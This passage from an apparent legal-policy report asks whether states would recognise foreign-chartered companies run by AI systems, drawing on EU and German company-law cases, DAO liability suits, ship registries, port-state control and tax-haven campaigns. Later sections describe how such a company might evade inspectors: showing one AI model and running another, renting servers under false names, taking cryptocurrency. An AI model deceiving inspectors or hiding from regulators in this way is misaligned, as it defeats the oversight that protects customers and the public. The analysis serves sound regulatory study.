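A foreign charter mainly helps a company establish its existence and authority. A country could accept that an AI-run company exists and still stop it from buying farmland or practising medicine.

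### Free choice inside the European Union

The EU comes closest to a duty of recognition, because its treaties give companies formed in one member state the right to set up in another. The European Court of Justice's *Centros Ltd v Erhvervs* (1999) concerned a Danish couple who owned an English company with £100 of capital that they had never paid in. The company had never traded, and its registered office was a friend's home. The couple wanted to run the whole business through a Danish branch to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement, then 200,000 kroner. Denmark refused to register the branch.

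The court ruled against Denmark. It held that choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law was not in itself an abuse, though Denmark could still punish actual fraud. It also distinguished rules on forming companies, which the Brydes had avoided, from rules on carrying on particular trades.

*Überseering* went further. A Dutch company of that name bought land in Düsseldorf in 1990 and hired a German firm to refurbish a garage and a motel there. Two Germans living in Düsseldorf later bought all its shares. When Überseering sued over bad paintwork, claiming about 1.16 million marks, the German courts held that its management had moved to Düsseldorf and that it therefore lacked the capacity to sue. But a different German court had ordered the company to pay its architects, apparently because the land register listed it as the owner, so it was still liable for its debts in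 Germany even though it could not enforce its rights there.

The European Court of Justice held that Germany had to recognise the legal capacity that Überseering had under Dutch law. Protecting creditors, employees or minority shareholders might justify some restrictions on a company, but could not justify denying its legal capacity.

The Netherlands had tried a milder approach, admitting foreign companies that did all their business there but requiring them to call themselves "formally foreign" and meet the Dutch minimum capital of €18,000. Directors were personally liable if their company fell short. The European Court of Justice considered these rules in *Inspire Art* (2003), a case about an art dealership registered in Folkestone, England, whose only director lived in The Hague. The court rejected the capital and liability rules. It also rejected the label, because an EU directive already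 listed what a member state could make a branch disclose.

The companies in these cases all had human directors, so applying the rulings to AI is an inference, but a fairly strong one. If Malta chartered companies with an AI system as sole manager, Germany would probably have to accept that they existed and could sue. A German rule requiring a human director would closely resemble the Danish capital rule, since both concern how founders set up a company. Germany would have much more freedom to apply a rule that only a doctor may sign an X-ray report, because that rule concerns how a trade is carried on. *Inspire Art* also suggests that Germany could not make a Maltese company's branch label itself "run by AI" unless EU law allowed the label.

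The treaty right excludes non-profit bodies, so an ownerless foundation might not benefit. A company that sold services would have a better claim, even if it had no shareholders to receive the profit.

These rulings also put pressure on stricter countries to relax their rules. After many German founders registered English companies, Germany introduced a form of limited company in 2008 that needs only €1 of capital. The Netherlands abolished its minimum capital requirement for private companies in 2012. If one member state chartered AI-run companies, others might stop requiring human directors so that businesses don't register abroad.

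### A Swiss company at a German racetrack

The BGH confirmed in *II ZR 158/06* (*Trabrennbahn*, 2008) that companies from outside the EU have no such right. A Swiss company had ended a lease and was suing for the land, unpaid rent and legal costs. The tenant argued that the company was managed from Germany and so had no legal capacity there.

A lower court had treated Switzerland like an EU member state because Swiss law closely resembled EU law. The BGH refused to do so because Switzerland had chosen not to join the European Economic Area and judges could not be expected to assess every country's legal system. It also found no duty of recognition in the General Agreement on Trade in Services or the European Convention on Human Rights. A draft German law would have applied the incorporation rule to companies from every country, but legislators had not passed it, and the court would not adopt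 the rule before they did.

The BGH nevertheless let the Swiss company sue by treating it as a German partnership, which needs no registration. This made its members personally liable for its debts without limit. The company then lost on the merits. In *11 U 231/04* (2007), the OLG Hamburg, a regional appeal court, had already applied the real-seat rule to a company from the Isle of Man, so registering offshore does not avoid the rule.

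Under this outcome, a human-owned company run by AI can collect its debts, but its owners lose their limited liability. An ownerless company is worse off. A partnership needs partners, and a German court would have nobody to treat as one, so the company might have no legal capacity at all. No German court appears to have ruled on such a case, so this too is inference.

An American charter would avoid much of the difficulty. Germany and the United States recognise each other's companies under a 1954 treaty, which German courts have relied on to apply the incorporation rule to American companies. The courts may ask for some genuine link with the United States, but they have accepted slight ones. They may therefore recognise a Wyoming DAO more readily than a similar company from the Marshall Islands or even Switzerland.

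German law may also be moving away from the real-seat rule. *Die Neuordnung des Internationalen Personengesellschaftsrechts* explains that a recent reform abandoned the real seat as the deciding factor for registered partnerships. The reform did not extend this change to foreign companies.

### A temple, a treaty body and places that are not states

English courts have recognised more unusual entities than an AI-run company. In *Bumper Development Corporation Ltd v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1991), the claimant was a Hindu temple in Tamil Nadu. According to Hinduism Today's *British Courts Free Siva Icon* (1991), London police had impounded a bronze of the god Siva that Bumper's chairman had sent to the British Museum for restoration. Bumper wanted it back, and the temple claimed it was stolen.

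English law would not have let an English temple sue in its own name. The Court of Appeal let this one sue because it was a legal person in India. The court relied on comity, the respect that courts show to other countries' laws. Lord Justice Purchas acknowledged the difficulty of recognising "little more than a pile of stones" as a claimant, but the temple won its claim to the bronze.

The ruling supports Chesterman's expectation that other countries would accept an AI system that one state had made a legal person. The temple could sue even though English law gave temples no such status, so the same gap should not automatically bar an AI system. But the temple's status was old and well established in Indian law, a human representative acted for it, and the claim was to recover its own property. A judge might be less willing to recognise a status that an island jurisdiction had recently created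 to earn fees.

Some state's law must still make the entity a legal person. In *Arab Monetary Fund v Hashim* (1991), the House of Lords considered a fund that 20 Arab states and Palestine had set up by treaty. Britain had not made the treaty part of its own law, but the fund could sue in England because the United Arab Emirates had made it a legal person under Emirati law.

Under the UK's *Foreign Corporations Act 1991*, a British court treats a company from an unrecognised territory as if Britain recognised that territory as a state, provided that "a settled court system" applies the territory's laws. Australia's *Foreign Corporations (Application of Laws) Act 1989* similarly makes diplomatic recognition irrelevant and relies on the law that people there actually apply.

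Neither Sealand nor Próspera fits the British act well. Sealand had no settled courts. Próspera is inside Honduras, which Britain recognises, and the act counts the laws of part of a recognised state only if the central government acknowledges them. Honduras's attorney general regards the zone's acts as void. A company on Próspera's register would therefore probably have difficulty getting an English court to recognise it, although the court might still protect transactions made before the Honduran ruling.

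### When an express ban changes the answer

In *Bumper*, English law did not grant the status in question, but it did not forbid it either. Judges have a much stronger reason to refuse recognition on public policy grounds when a legislature has forbidden the status. Utah's courts would not need the public policy exception, because the state's statute already bars recognition. Idaho's statute is worded more narrowly, which leaves a judge more room to accept a foreign grant.

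England has no ban on AI legal personality. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, covers separate legal personality for AI. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the commission did not think current systems were clearly advanced enough for this, but expected the option to receive more attention. A judge could hardly conclude from this that England has a settled policy against AI personhood.

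A foreign company run by AI could argue that these bans do not cover companies. Even in Utah, a judge would have to read the ban broadly to refuse to recognise the company. A company from Delaware could also argue that the US Constitution limits how far states may burden businesses from other states. A company from an island would have a weaker version of that argument.

### Where an AI-run company has its seat

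German courts look for the place where management's basic decisions are put into practice day to day. If a company's directors meet in Stuttgart, that place is usually Stuttgart. The test is harder to apply to an AI system, which might make a decision in a Finnish data centre, carry it out through software in Ireland and move both operations to Ohio overnight because electricity is cheaper there.

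| Possible seat | Reason to choose it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The servers | The system computes its decisions there | A cloud provider can move the work within seconds |
| The developer's office | Training there shaped how the system decides | The developer does not run the company, and thousands of unrelated companies would share its seat |
| The host state | The registered office is a fixed address | The real-seat rule would become the incorporation rule |
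| The customers' country | The company's conduct affects people there | Customers do not manage a company, and may live in 50 countries |
| The home of whoever can instruct or stop the system | That person has the last word | An ownerless company may have no such person |

The best guide to the entity's real seat is the location of the person who can instruct or stop the AI system, because the real-seat rule is about control. For a human-owned company, a court could look at where the owner lives, much as the German appeal court did when Düsseldorf residents bought Überseering. For a DAO in Ras Al Khaimah, it could look at where the council members work, if they do more than sign documents.

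Without such a person, a court would have little evidence of where the company's seat is. Some German judges have presumed that a company's seat is where it is registered when there is no evidence that it is elsewhere. If they did so here, the companies furthest from human control would escape the real-seat rule most easily. A court could try to prevent this by treating the location of the servers as the seat, but the AI system could then rent servers in a country with more favourable law.

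The problem predates modern AI. In *Überseering*, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces European market rules in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, argued that a company's centre of administration was becoming harder to find in a computerised economy where decision-makers need not be physically present, and that this counted against the rule. A legislature that wanted to keep the rule could define the seat of an AI-run company, for example as the home of a named responsible person.

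### Trading without a recognised entity

Two American cases about DAOs show what people risk when they do business without a separate legal entity. The members of a company that a court refused to recognise could be in much the same position, although neither DAO had a charter for a court to reject.

The bZx DAO ran a cryptocurrency lending and trading service. After a phishing attack allegedly cost users $55 million, nineteen of them sued the DAO's founders, investors and related companies. In March 2023 the US District Court for the Southern District of California let the main claim against the defendants proceed in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, the ruling that Milei cited. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they never meant to.

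Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can collect the whole debt from any one of them. If 100 token holders were partners and only one had money, that person could have to pay all $55 million. Frankel (2023), in *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law*, reads the judge's reasoning as exposing everyone who was eligible to vote in 2021 to liability. But Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* notes that the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss. He took the users' allegations as true and did not order anyone to pay.

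A later ruling on another organisation, Lido DAO, was narrower. According to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), the court distinguished investors who had allegedly taken part in governance from one the complaint did not accuse of taking part. Merely holding tokens may therefore not be enough to make someone a partner.

The bZx DAO was later renamed Ooki DAO, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, sued it for running an illegal trading platform. The CFTC delivered the legal papers through the DAO's chat box and online forum. Nobody defended the case. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer explaining that anyone who appeared in court might have proved they were a member, and so personally liable.

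In June 2023 the court held in a default judgment that Ooki DAO was a "person" under the commodities statute, according to Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023). In that statute, the word covers associations as well as companies, as Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO* explains. The CFTC (2023) announced a penalty of $643,542 and permanent bans on trading and registration. The order also applied to the firms that hosted the DAO's website or registered its domain name, which could take the site down without any member's cooperation.

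A charter would have helped the token holders. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* points to laws in Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming that limit members' liability. If the founders had registered the DAO in Wyoming, a California court would normally have applied Wyoming law to the members' liability.

An ownerless AI business would have no token holders to sue. An AI system is not a person, so it cannot form a partnership, either alone or with another AI system. Its victims would have to sue the developer, the person who launched it or a firm that knowingly helped it. If a country did not recognise the system, it would lose its own rights there, because nobody could sue to collect money owed to it or hold land on its behalf. Courts could still shut down its website.

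### One company in Ohio, London and Frankfurt

A hypothetical company sells frost warnings to fruit growers. An imaginary island outside the EU chartered it with no owners and an AI system as its sole manager. The company wants to buy a small plot for a weather station, open a bank account and sue a grower who owes it $20,000. Asterisks in the table mark inferred answers, because no reported ruling covers a company like this.

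| | Ohio | London | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Probably* | Probably* | Yes if its seat is on the island; doubtful if it is in Germany* |
| May the AI system act for it? | Probably* | Probably* | Only if island law governs* |
| Can it buy the plot? | Probably, unless a limit on foreign buyers applies* | Not without an identifiable owner or officer* | Probably not without a human representative* |
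| Can it open an account? | Unlikely without a human* | Unlikely without a human* | Unlikely without a human* |
| Can it sue the grower? | Yes, after registering if it does business there* | Yes, perhaps after putting up money for costs* | Only if it has legal capacity* |

Under the internal-affairs doctrine, an Ohio court would apply the island's law to decide whether the company exists and how it is managed. If the company's activities in Ohio amounted to doing business there, it would have to register with the state before it could pursue the claim. It would also need a lawyer, since a company generally cannot represent itself in court. The grower could argue that a lawyer hired by software has no authority, but the court would decide that under island law too.

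If Ohio enacted HB 469, the grower would have a better argument, because a judge might rule that the bill's ban on AI managers overrides island law. But the company could probably continue the lawsuit by having a human officer approve it, if island law allowed the company to appoint one.

In London, *Bumper* and the incorporation rule make recognition likely, and the lawsuit would be easier than the land purchase. The court could order the company to provide security for the grower's legal costs if the company seemed unable to pay them. Since 2022, foreign entities buying land in England have had to register their beneficial owners first, or details of their managing officers if they have no such owners. An AI system is neither a human nor a legal entity, so the company might be unable to complete the form truthfully. If so, the Land Registry would not record the company as the owner, even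 though English law recognised its existence.

In Frankfurt, the result depends on where the court places the company's seat. If the seat were on the island, island law would apply and the company could sue. If it were in another country that follows the incorporation rule, German courts would generally accept that country's reference to island law, and the company could again sue. If it were in Germany, perhaps because a local contractor kept the system running, the company could not be treated as a partnership because it has no members, and the grower might escape the debt. The company might still have to pay claims brought against it, as the architects' case against Überseering showed.

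The same company would rely on *Überseering* if it were chartered in Malta, and on the 1954 treaty if it were chartered in Wyoming. Either would probably establish its capacity to sue, but not whether it could complete the purchase. A notary has to certify a sale of German land and must refuse if a foreign buyer has not disclosed its beneficial owners. If a company has no such owner, German law counts its legal representatives as the beneficial owners, and they are expected to be human.

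Opening a bank account raises the same difficulty in all three places. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify the people who own or control a corporate customer or, if no owner qualifies, a person who manages it. The frost-warning company cannot name such a person, so a bank can refuse it an account without deciding whether the company legally exists.

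## What ship registration shows about competition between flags

Each state decides which ships may fly its flag, and other states must normally accept its decision. By contrast, a country can often refuse to recognise a foreign company's charter, because no worldwide treaty forbids this. Shipowners have used the flag rule for about a century to choose who regulates them. Governments tried to restrict where owners could register their ships, and failed. They had more success once they began inspecting foreign ships in their own ports.

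### How an open registry works

Many countries reserve their flags for ships that their own citizens or companies own. An open registry accepts owners from almost anywhere, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience. The *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa, was typical of ships on open registries. In 1997 a Cypriot company owned it, a Scottish firm managed it and Ukrainians crewed it, but it flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean country.

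Saint Vincent required little paperwork from the owner. According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's judgment in a later dispute, *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999), the owner had to pay a year's fee and provide evidence that the ship had left its previous register. A company formed in Saint Vincent represented the owner there.

In return, the owner gets a nationality for the ship. Without one, any country's warships may board it on the high seas. Open registries also tend to offer low taxes and let owners hire crew from any country. The largest registries compete on service too. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) lists round-the-clock staffing, predictable prices and a good record with port inspectors among their attractions.

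The flag state is supposed to police the ship in exchange. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires it to control "administrative, technical and social matters", including the condition of the hull and the treatment of the crew. Small states usually leave ship surveys to classification societies, private bodies that check ships against international rules. The shipowner pays for the survey, so a strict surveyor risks losing a client.

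Private firms often run ship registers. Companies based in Virginia run those of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, because shipowners want offices in the world's shipping centres and small states have few officials to spare. This helps explain how Liberia could sell a dependable flag despite being badly governed. Its register kept working through two civil wars. But a private operator earns more by admitting more ships. Gabon handed its register to Intershipping Services, a firm in the United Arab Emirates, in 2018. *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) reports that by 2024 Gabon's register was the fastest-growing by tonnage, mainly because it admitted tankers that evade sanctions.

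Open registries grew rapidly after the Second World War, when Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted shipowners with lower taxes and lighter rules. Open registries now hold more than 70 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body UNCTAD, lists 447 million deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity) registered in Liberia in January 2026, 350 million in Panama and 318 million in the Marshall Islands. These three countries register about 45 per cent of the world total but own very few ships. The largest owners are in Greece, China and Japan.

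### The failure of the "genuine link"

In 1956 the International Law Commission, which drafts treaties for the UN, proposed that states should have to recognise a ship's nationality only if there was a "genuine link" between the ship and its flag state. Governments kept the link when they adopted a treaty in 1958, but they deleted the words that made it a condition of recognition. The current Convention on the Law of the Sea follows the 1958 version, and neither treaty defines "genuine link".

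Guinean patrol boats arrested the *Saiga* in October 1997, and Saint Vincent, its flag state, sued. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's flag because Saint Vincent had no authority over the owner or operator, and so lacked the required "genuine link" to the ship. ITLOS rejected this argument. It held that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. A country that suspects a flag state of neglect may report the facts to that state, which must then investigate.

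Even the expiry of the *Saiga*'s provisional registration certificate about six weeks before the arrest did not help Guinea, because Saint Vincent had consistently treated the ship as its own and Guinea had not questioned its nationality until a year later.

The ruling was probably wise as well as convenient. As Cavalcanti de Mello Filho points out, the opposite result would have cast doubt on most of the world's fleet. The owner's nationality is also a poor guide to whether a flag state does its job, since the Marshall Islands supervises foreign-owned ships well.

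Governments had meanwhile tried to define the link by treaty. Under the 1986 UN convention on ship registration, a satisfactory part of the crew would have to be citizens or residents of the flag state. The company that owned the ship would have to be established or have its main place of business there. If it met neither condition, a local representative or manager would be enough, according to IAPH's *Registration of Ships*, a summary from the international ports association. This last option is close to the local agent that the DAO laws require, and an owner could satisfy it by hiring one person.

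The convention needs 40 member states with at least a quarter of world tonnage to take effect. *Convention des Nations Unies sur les conditions d'immatriculation des navires*, the official UN record, lists 15 members, the latest of which joined in 2012. Liberia, the largest open registry, has been a member since 2005, so the terms evidently do not deter it. Panama, Greece, China and Japan have not joined.

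### Inspection in port

A ship in port is on the territory of the country that owns the port, which can inspect it whatever flag it flies. Port-state control is the organised use of this power. European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to share the work under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which now has 27 active members, including Canada. An inspection works as follows:

1. A shared database gives each ship a risk rating based on its type, age, flag, manager and past inspections. Inspectors see high-risk ships about twice a year and low-risk ones every two or three years.
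2. An inspector boards and checks the certificates, then examines the ship more closely if something looks wrong.
3. The owner gets a deadline for minor faults. If the ship is dangerous, the inspector detains it until the owner has repaired it.
4. The members can ban a ship from all their ports after repeated detentions.

Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 ship inspections in 2025 and found faults during 9,879 of them, according to the organization's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans.

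They also publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on three years of inspections. The method takes a detention rate of 7 per cent as normal and allows for chance. If inspectors examined a flag's ships *N* times, the two boundaries are

0.07*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*)).

A flag with more detentions than the upper boundary goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower boundary goes on the white list. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections, which puts its boundaries at 433 and 369. They had 338 detentions, so Panama is on the white list.

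| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 299 | 0 | 0% | White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The lists changed what registries compete on. A ship earns nothing while it is detained, and only ships with white-listed flags can qualify as low-risk and be inspected less often. Owners who use European ports will therefore pay for a respectable flag, and a registry that admits bad ships makes its flag less valuable to all its other customers.

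Panama's recent conduct fits this account. Its officials found that ships more than 15 years old accounted for over 70 per cent of detentions between 2023 and mid-2025, and they stopped admitting older tankers and bulk carriers. Panama also expelled ships linked to sanctions evasion. Lloyd's List reported that Panama's fleet shrank by 1.9 per cent while the flag was still on the Paris grey list. The flag has since moved up to the white list. Port inspections don't fully explain these changes, because pressure from sanctioning governments also contributed.

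### Crews and unions

Port inspectors also enforce labour rules. The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 sets minimum standards for seafarers' contracts, pay, rest and medical care. Its members apply it to every ship that calls at their ports, including ships from countries that have not joined, so an owner cannot avoid these standards there by choosing a flag outside the convention. For three months in 2024, inspectors under the Paris MoU paid special attention to wages and employment contracts. It reports that they detained 30 of 3,863 ships over these matters, or 0.78 per cent. Most employers seem to have had their papers in order, although an inspector may not detect false wage records in a few hours on board.

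The International Transport Workers' Federation, a global group of unions, has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948. It failed to return ships to the flags of their owners' countries, but it has had more success in raising pay. Dockworkers in some ports may refuse to handle a ship whose owner has not signed a union-approved agreement, and a day's delay can cost the owner more than the higher wages. Thousands of ships now sail under such agreements.

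EU law limits this pressure. When the Finnish ferry company Viking Line planned to move its ship *Rosella* to the Estonian flag and hire a cheaper crew, the federation told its member unions not to negotiate with the company. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that such action restricted Viking's freedom to set up in another member state, the same freedom that protected the English company in *Centros*. The unions could justify the action only if jobs or conditions were under serious threat and milder steps would not be enough.

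### How much safer ships became

The evidence suggests but does not prove that port inspections improve ships. The Tokyo memorandum organisation, the equivalent body for Asia and the Pacific, bases its case for inspections on casualty rates, which have fallen and correlate strongly with detention rates, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But newer ships and better navigation equipment could have reduced both rates, and the memorandum organisation is judging its own work.

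Detention rates alone are hard to interpret, since a rise may mean worse ships or better-targeted inspections. In the Paris MoU region, the rate rose from 2.99 per cent in 2019 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, and the Paris MoU found no single type of fault behind the increase.

The evidence is clearer that an open registry is no longer a sign of a bad ship. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, scores flags on 19 criteria. Container News' *ICS releases 2025–2026 Flag State Performance Table* reports that the five largest open registries each have at most one poor mark. Shipowners have an interest in that conclusion, but the port inspectors' white list supports it.

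Port-state control did not bring ownership, tax revenue or seafaring jobs back to the countries that had lost them, and open registries kept growing under it. The shipping record is encouraging for a state worried that AI-run companies will harm customers, because the state can check a company's conduct wherever it is chartered. The record is much less encouraging for a state worried that AI systems will accumulate wealth, because that concern is about who owns and controls the business, and the shipping rules that failed were the ones on ownership.

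### Ships that avoid reputable ports

Port-state control depends on owners wanting to use the ports. After Western governments capped the price of Russian oil in late 2022, a growing number of tanker owners did not need to. Their ships load in Russia, deliver to buyers who ignore the cap, and pass European coasts without stopping. Together with ships that carry Iranian and Venezuelan oil, these tankers are known as the shadow fleet. The insurer Allianz, which Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites, estimates the fleet at about 600 tankers, or 17 per cent of the world's tanker fleet. The Paris MoU acknowledges that its inspection system does not cover ships that pass through its members' waters without calling at a port.

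As the larger registries expelled these tankers, their owners moved them to weaker registries. By September 2025, 134 ships had changed flag within three months of coming under sanctions, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Why researchers want EU coastal authorities, UK coastguard, Royal Navy to detain*. The Cook Islands registered about 50 ageing tankers in 2024. Its government expected the whole register to bring in only 66,000 New Zealand dollars a year, which would barely cover the legal fees if a spill led to a lawsuit. A host state can evidently misjudge whether the business is worth the risk, especially if a private operator runs it.

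Other owners invented a registration. *Flags of inconvenience*, by the research group CREA, compared ownership and flag records for 590 tankers that had carried Russian oil since January 2024, and counted 113 that had flown a false flag in the first nine months of 2025. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, counts false flags in every trade. Its total rose from 529 ships in April 2026 to 587 in November (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Criminals set up websites that imitate a government's register, and some ships claim the flag of a country that has no international register.

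The people harmed have little hope of compensation. The tanker *Caroline Bezengi* was carrying Russian oil when it got into difficulty off Yemen in June 2026, apparently after an explosion, and it later leaked crude near a protected area off Oman. Journalists could not reach the Shanghai company listed in shipping databases as its owner, according to MarineLink's *Crude Oil Spills From Shadow Fleet Tanker Off Oman* (2026). Reuters' *Oman Says Massive Oil Spill from Grounded Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) reported that the slick covered about 390 square kilometres by August 10. A false flag also voids a ship's insurance, an expert warned in GTR's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil*.

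Governments have had some success against false flags, because a ship with a false flag is legally stateless and warships may board it. On December 1, 2026, an EU naval force boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it had no nationality. A month earlier, the United States had imposed sanctions on people and firms accused of running fraudulent registers for Iran's tankers (Schuler 2026, *U.S. Targets Fraudulent Ship Registries Used by Iran’s Shadow Fleet*). In the Russian trade, the number of falsely flagged ships fell from 138 to 48 in the year to July 2026.

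Many of the owners, however, switched flags and kept trading. *The results and limits of European states' interventions* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, describes ships that exchange a false flag for a valid but weak one, such as Sierra Leone's, before they reach European waters. Others now fly Russia's flag. ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026) explains that this deprives coastal states of their best legal ground for boarding. The drawback for Russia is that it can no longer deny responsibility for the ships.

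Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks other states can go further. If a flag state is persistently unwilling, rather than unable, to control its ships, he argues that another country may disregard its flag while accepting that the registration is valid. Britain did something similar in 1826, when it authorised its navy to seize armed Greek merchant ships that Greece's government could not restrain. His theory is hard to reconcile with the *Saiga* judgment, in which the tribunal found nothing in the duties of flag states that lets others refuse recognition. It would also be difficult to prove that a government is unwilling and not merely careless. A state that wants to reject an AI-run company's charter has an easier task, because it does not have to prove that another government was unwilling or careless.

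### Arresting an AI system

Courts in a port country can also arrest a ship to secure a private debt. Suppose a tanker leaves Rotterdam with a $2 million fuel bill unpaid. When it next enters a port whose courts allow such arrests, the fuel supplier can ask a judge to hold the ship. The owner normally gets the ship back by providing a guarantee, often from its insurer, and the case continues. If the owner provides no guarantee, the court can have the ship sold.

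Leibo and colleagues propose this as a model for AI systems whose owner is dead or unknown. A court that ruled against the system could seize its operating capital or "arrest" its core software. Seizing the capital is the more promising option, provided the money is in a bank account the court can reach.

Arresting software would accomplish much less than arresting a ship. A tanker is worth millions and cannot operate elsewhere while it is held in Rotterdam. An AI system built on a freely downloadable model would fetch little at auction, and another copy could carry on the business from a different country. A court could try to seize whatever the copies must share, such as the company's web address or the key to its digital wallet, though it might not find the key.

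Debts that customers owe the company would be a better target. Suppose a company with a foreign charter and no owner has an AI system that writes subtitles for French broadcasters. The system attributes a made-up confession to a politician, and she wins €200,000 in damages. If one broadcaster pays the company €50,000 a month, a French court could order it to pay the politician instead for the next four months. The broadcaster's debt would remain in France even if the company moved its software abroad. The company could avoid the order by demanding payment in advance or giving up its French customers, but it would lose business either way.

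### What could serve as the port

The subtitle company never has to enter a harbour, so a state that wanted to check it would need another place the company cannot easily avoid.

| Possible port | Why the company needs it | How it might manage without |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or card network | Ordinary customers pay through it | Take cryptocurrency from customers willing to use it |
| Cloud provider | The AI system runs on its machines | Rent from small providers in several countries |
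| Model developer | It controls access to its own AI model | Use a model that anyone can download |
| Large business customers | They provide most of the revenue | Sell to many small customers abroad |

Banks are the hardest of these to avoid, but they mainly check who controls a company. That check resembles the genuine link requirement more than a port inspection, and a nominee director could satisfy it, much as a local representative would have satisfied the 1986 convention. Cloud providers and large customers are better placed to see what the AI system does.

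Inspectors of AI-run companies would face problems that port inspectors do not. A shipowner cannot swap the hull after an inspection, but the subtitle company could show an inspector one AI model and run another an hour later. A ship also has a crew, who can complain about conditions or give evidence, and a captain whom a court can put on trial. Port inspectors enforce treaties on safety, pollution and labour that most flag states had already accepted, but no comparable standards exist for companies run by AI.

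Software could also evade regulation more easily than tankers do. Satellites can see a shadow tanker, which often has to pass through narrow straits, and its owner accepts the risk because a single cargo can be worth tens of millions of dollars. An AI-run company that takes cryptocurrency and rents servers under false names has much less to hide and could profit from much smaller sales. Its main constraint would be demand, since French broadcasters are unlikely to buy subtitles from a supplier they cannot identify or sue. The companies best able to operate without legal recognition would be those whose customers also want to stay hidden, or whose income comes from theft and extortion.

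## What the campaigns against tax havens achieved and what they displaced

Money in a tax haven and the charter of an AI-run company exist only as entries in records that another country controls, whereas inspectors can board a tanker. Governments have campaigned against tax havens since the late 1990s, and banks and land registries keep enough figures for economists to estimate how much of the money left the havens and where it went.

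People use tax havens in two main ways. Individuals keep savings there without declaring the income at home, which is illegal. Multinational companies book profits there that they earned elsewhere, which is often lawful. The first campaign covered both practices, the campaigns of 2009 to 2014 dealt with undeclared savings, and the minimum tax agreed in 2021 deals with company profits.

### The list of 2000

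A 1998 OECD report on "harmful tax competition" described a tax haven as a place with little or no tax that also withheld information from foreign tax offices, applied its rules in secret or required no real local activity. In June 2000 the OECD named 35 such places. Its members were supposed to penalise any that refused to reform, for example by no longer letting companies deduct payments to those places from their taxable profits.

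The OECD cannot impose taxes, so the threat depended on its members. Switzerland and Luxembourg, two members with strict bank secrecy, had abstained from the 1998 report, and small states complained that rich ones did not follow the rules. In May 2001 the American Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, announced that the United States would not help dictate other countries' tax systems. The OECD then dropped most of its demands except the exchange of information. Nearly all the listed places promised to cooperate, and by 2002 only seven remained on the list.

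These promises required little of the havens. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) shows that most havens kept refusing to sign information treaties until the financial crisis.

### Twelve treaties each

In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened uncooperative havens with economic sanctions. The OECD listed 42 of them and counted a haven as compliant once it had signed at least 12 information-exchange treaties. Within five days every haven had agreed to sign that many, and the G20 declared that "the era of bank secrecy is over". The havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

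The treaties were weak because a tax office could ask only about a specific taxpayer it already had documented reasons to suspect. France, for example, could not ask Switzerland for a list of French account holders. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. The threshold was also easy to meet because havens could sign treaties with each other. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were of this kind, which did nothing for the countries losing tax.

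Johannesen and Zucman describe how one of France's richest people responded after France and Switzerland strengthened their treaty. Someone taped her and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money went back to France only after newspapers reported on the tapes.

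To find out how common such moves were, Johannesen and Zucman used confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositor's country, for every quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs of countries that had signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that had not. A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 per cent. Multinational companies and other depositors with no reason to react probably own about half of these deposits, so the fall among tax evaders may have been nearer 22 per cent.

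Little of this money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Each time a country signed a treaty with one haven, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2 per cent in each haven with which it had no treaty, but not in havens with which it already had one. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15 per cent of its foreign deposits between 2007 and 2011, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 per cent. Total deposits across all the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. A haven could therefore attract customers by signing only 12 treaties.

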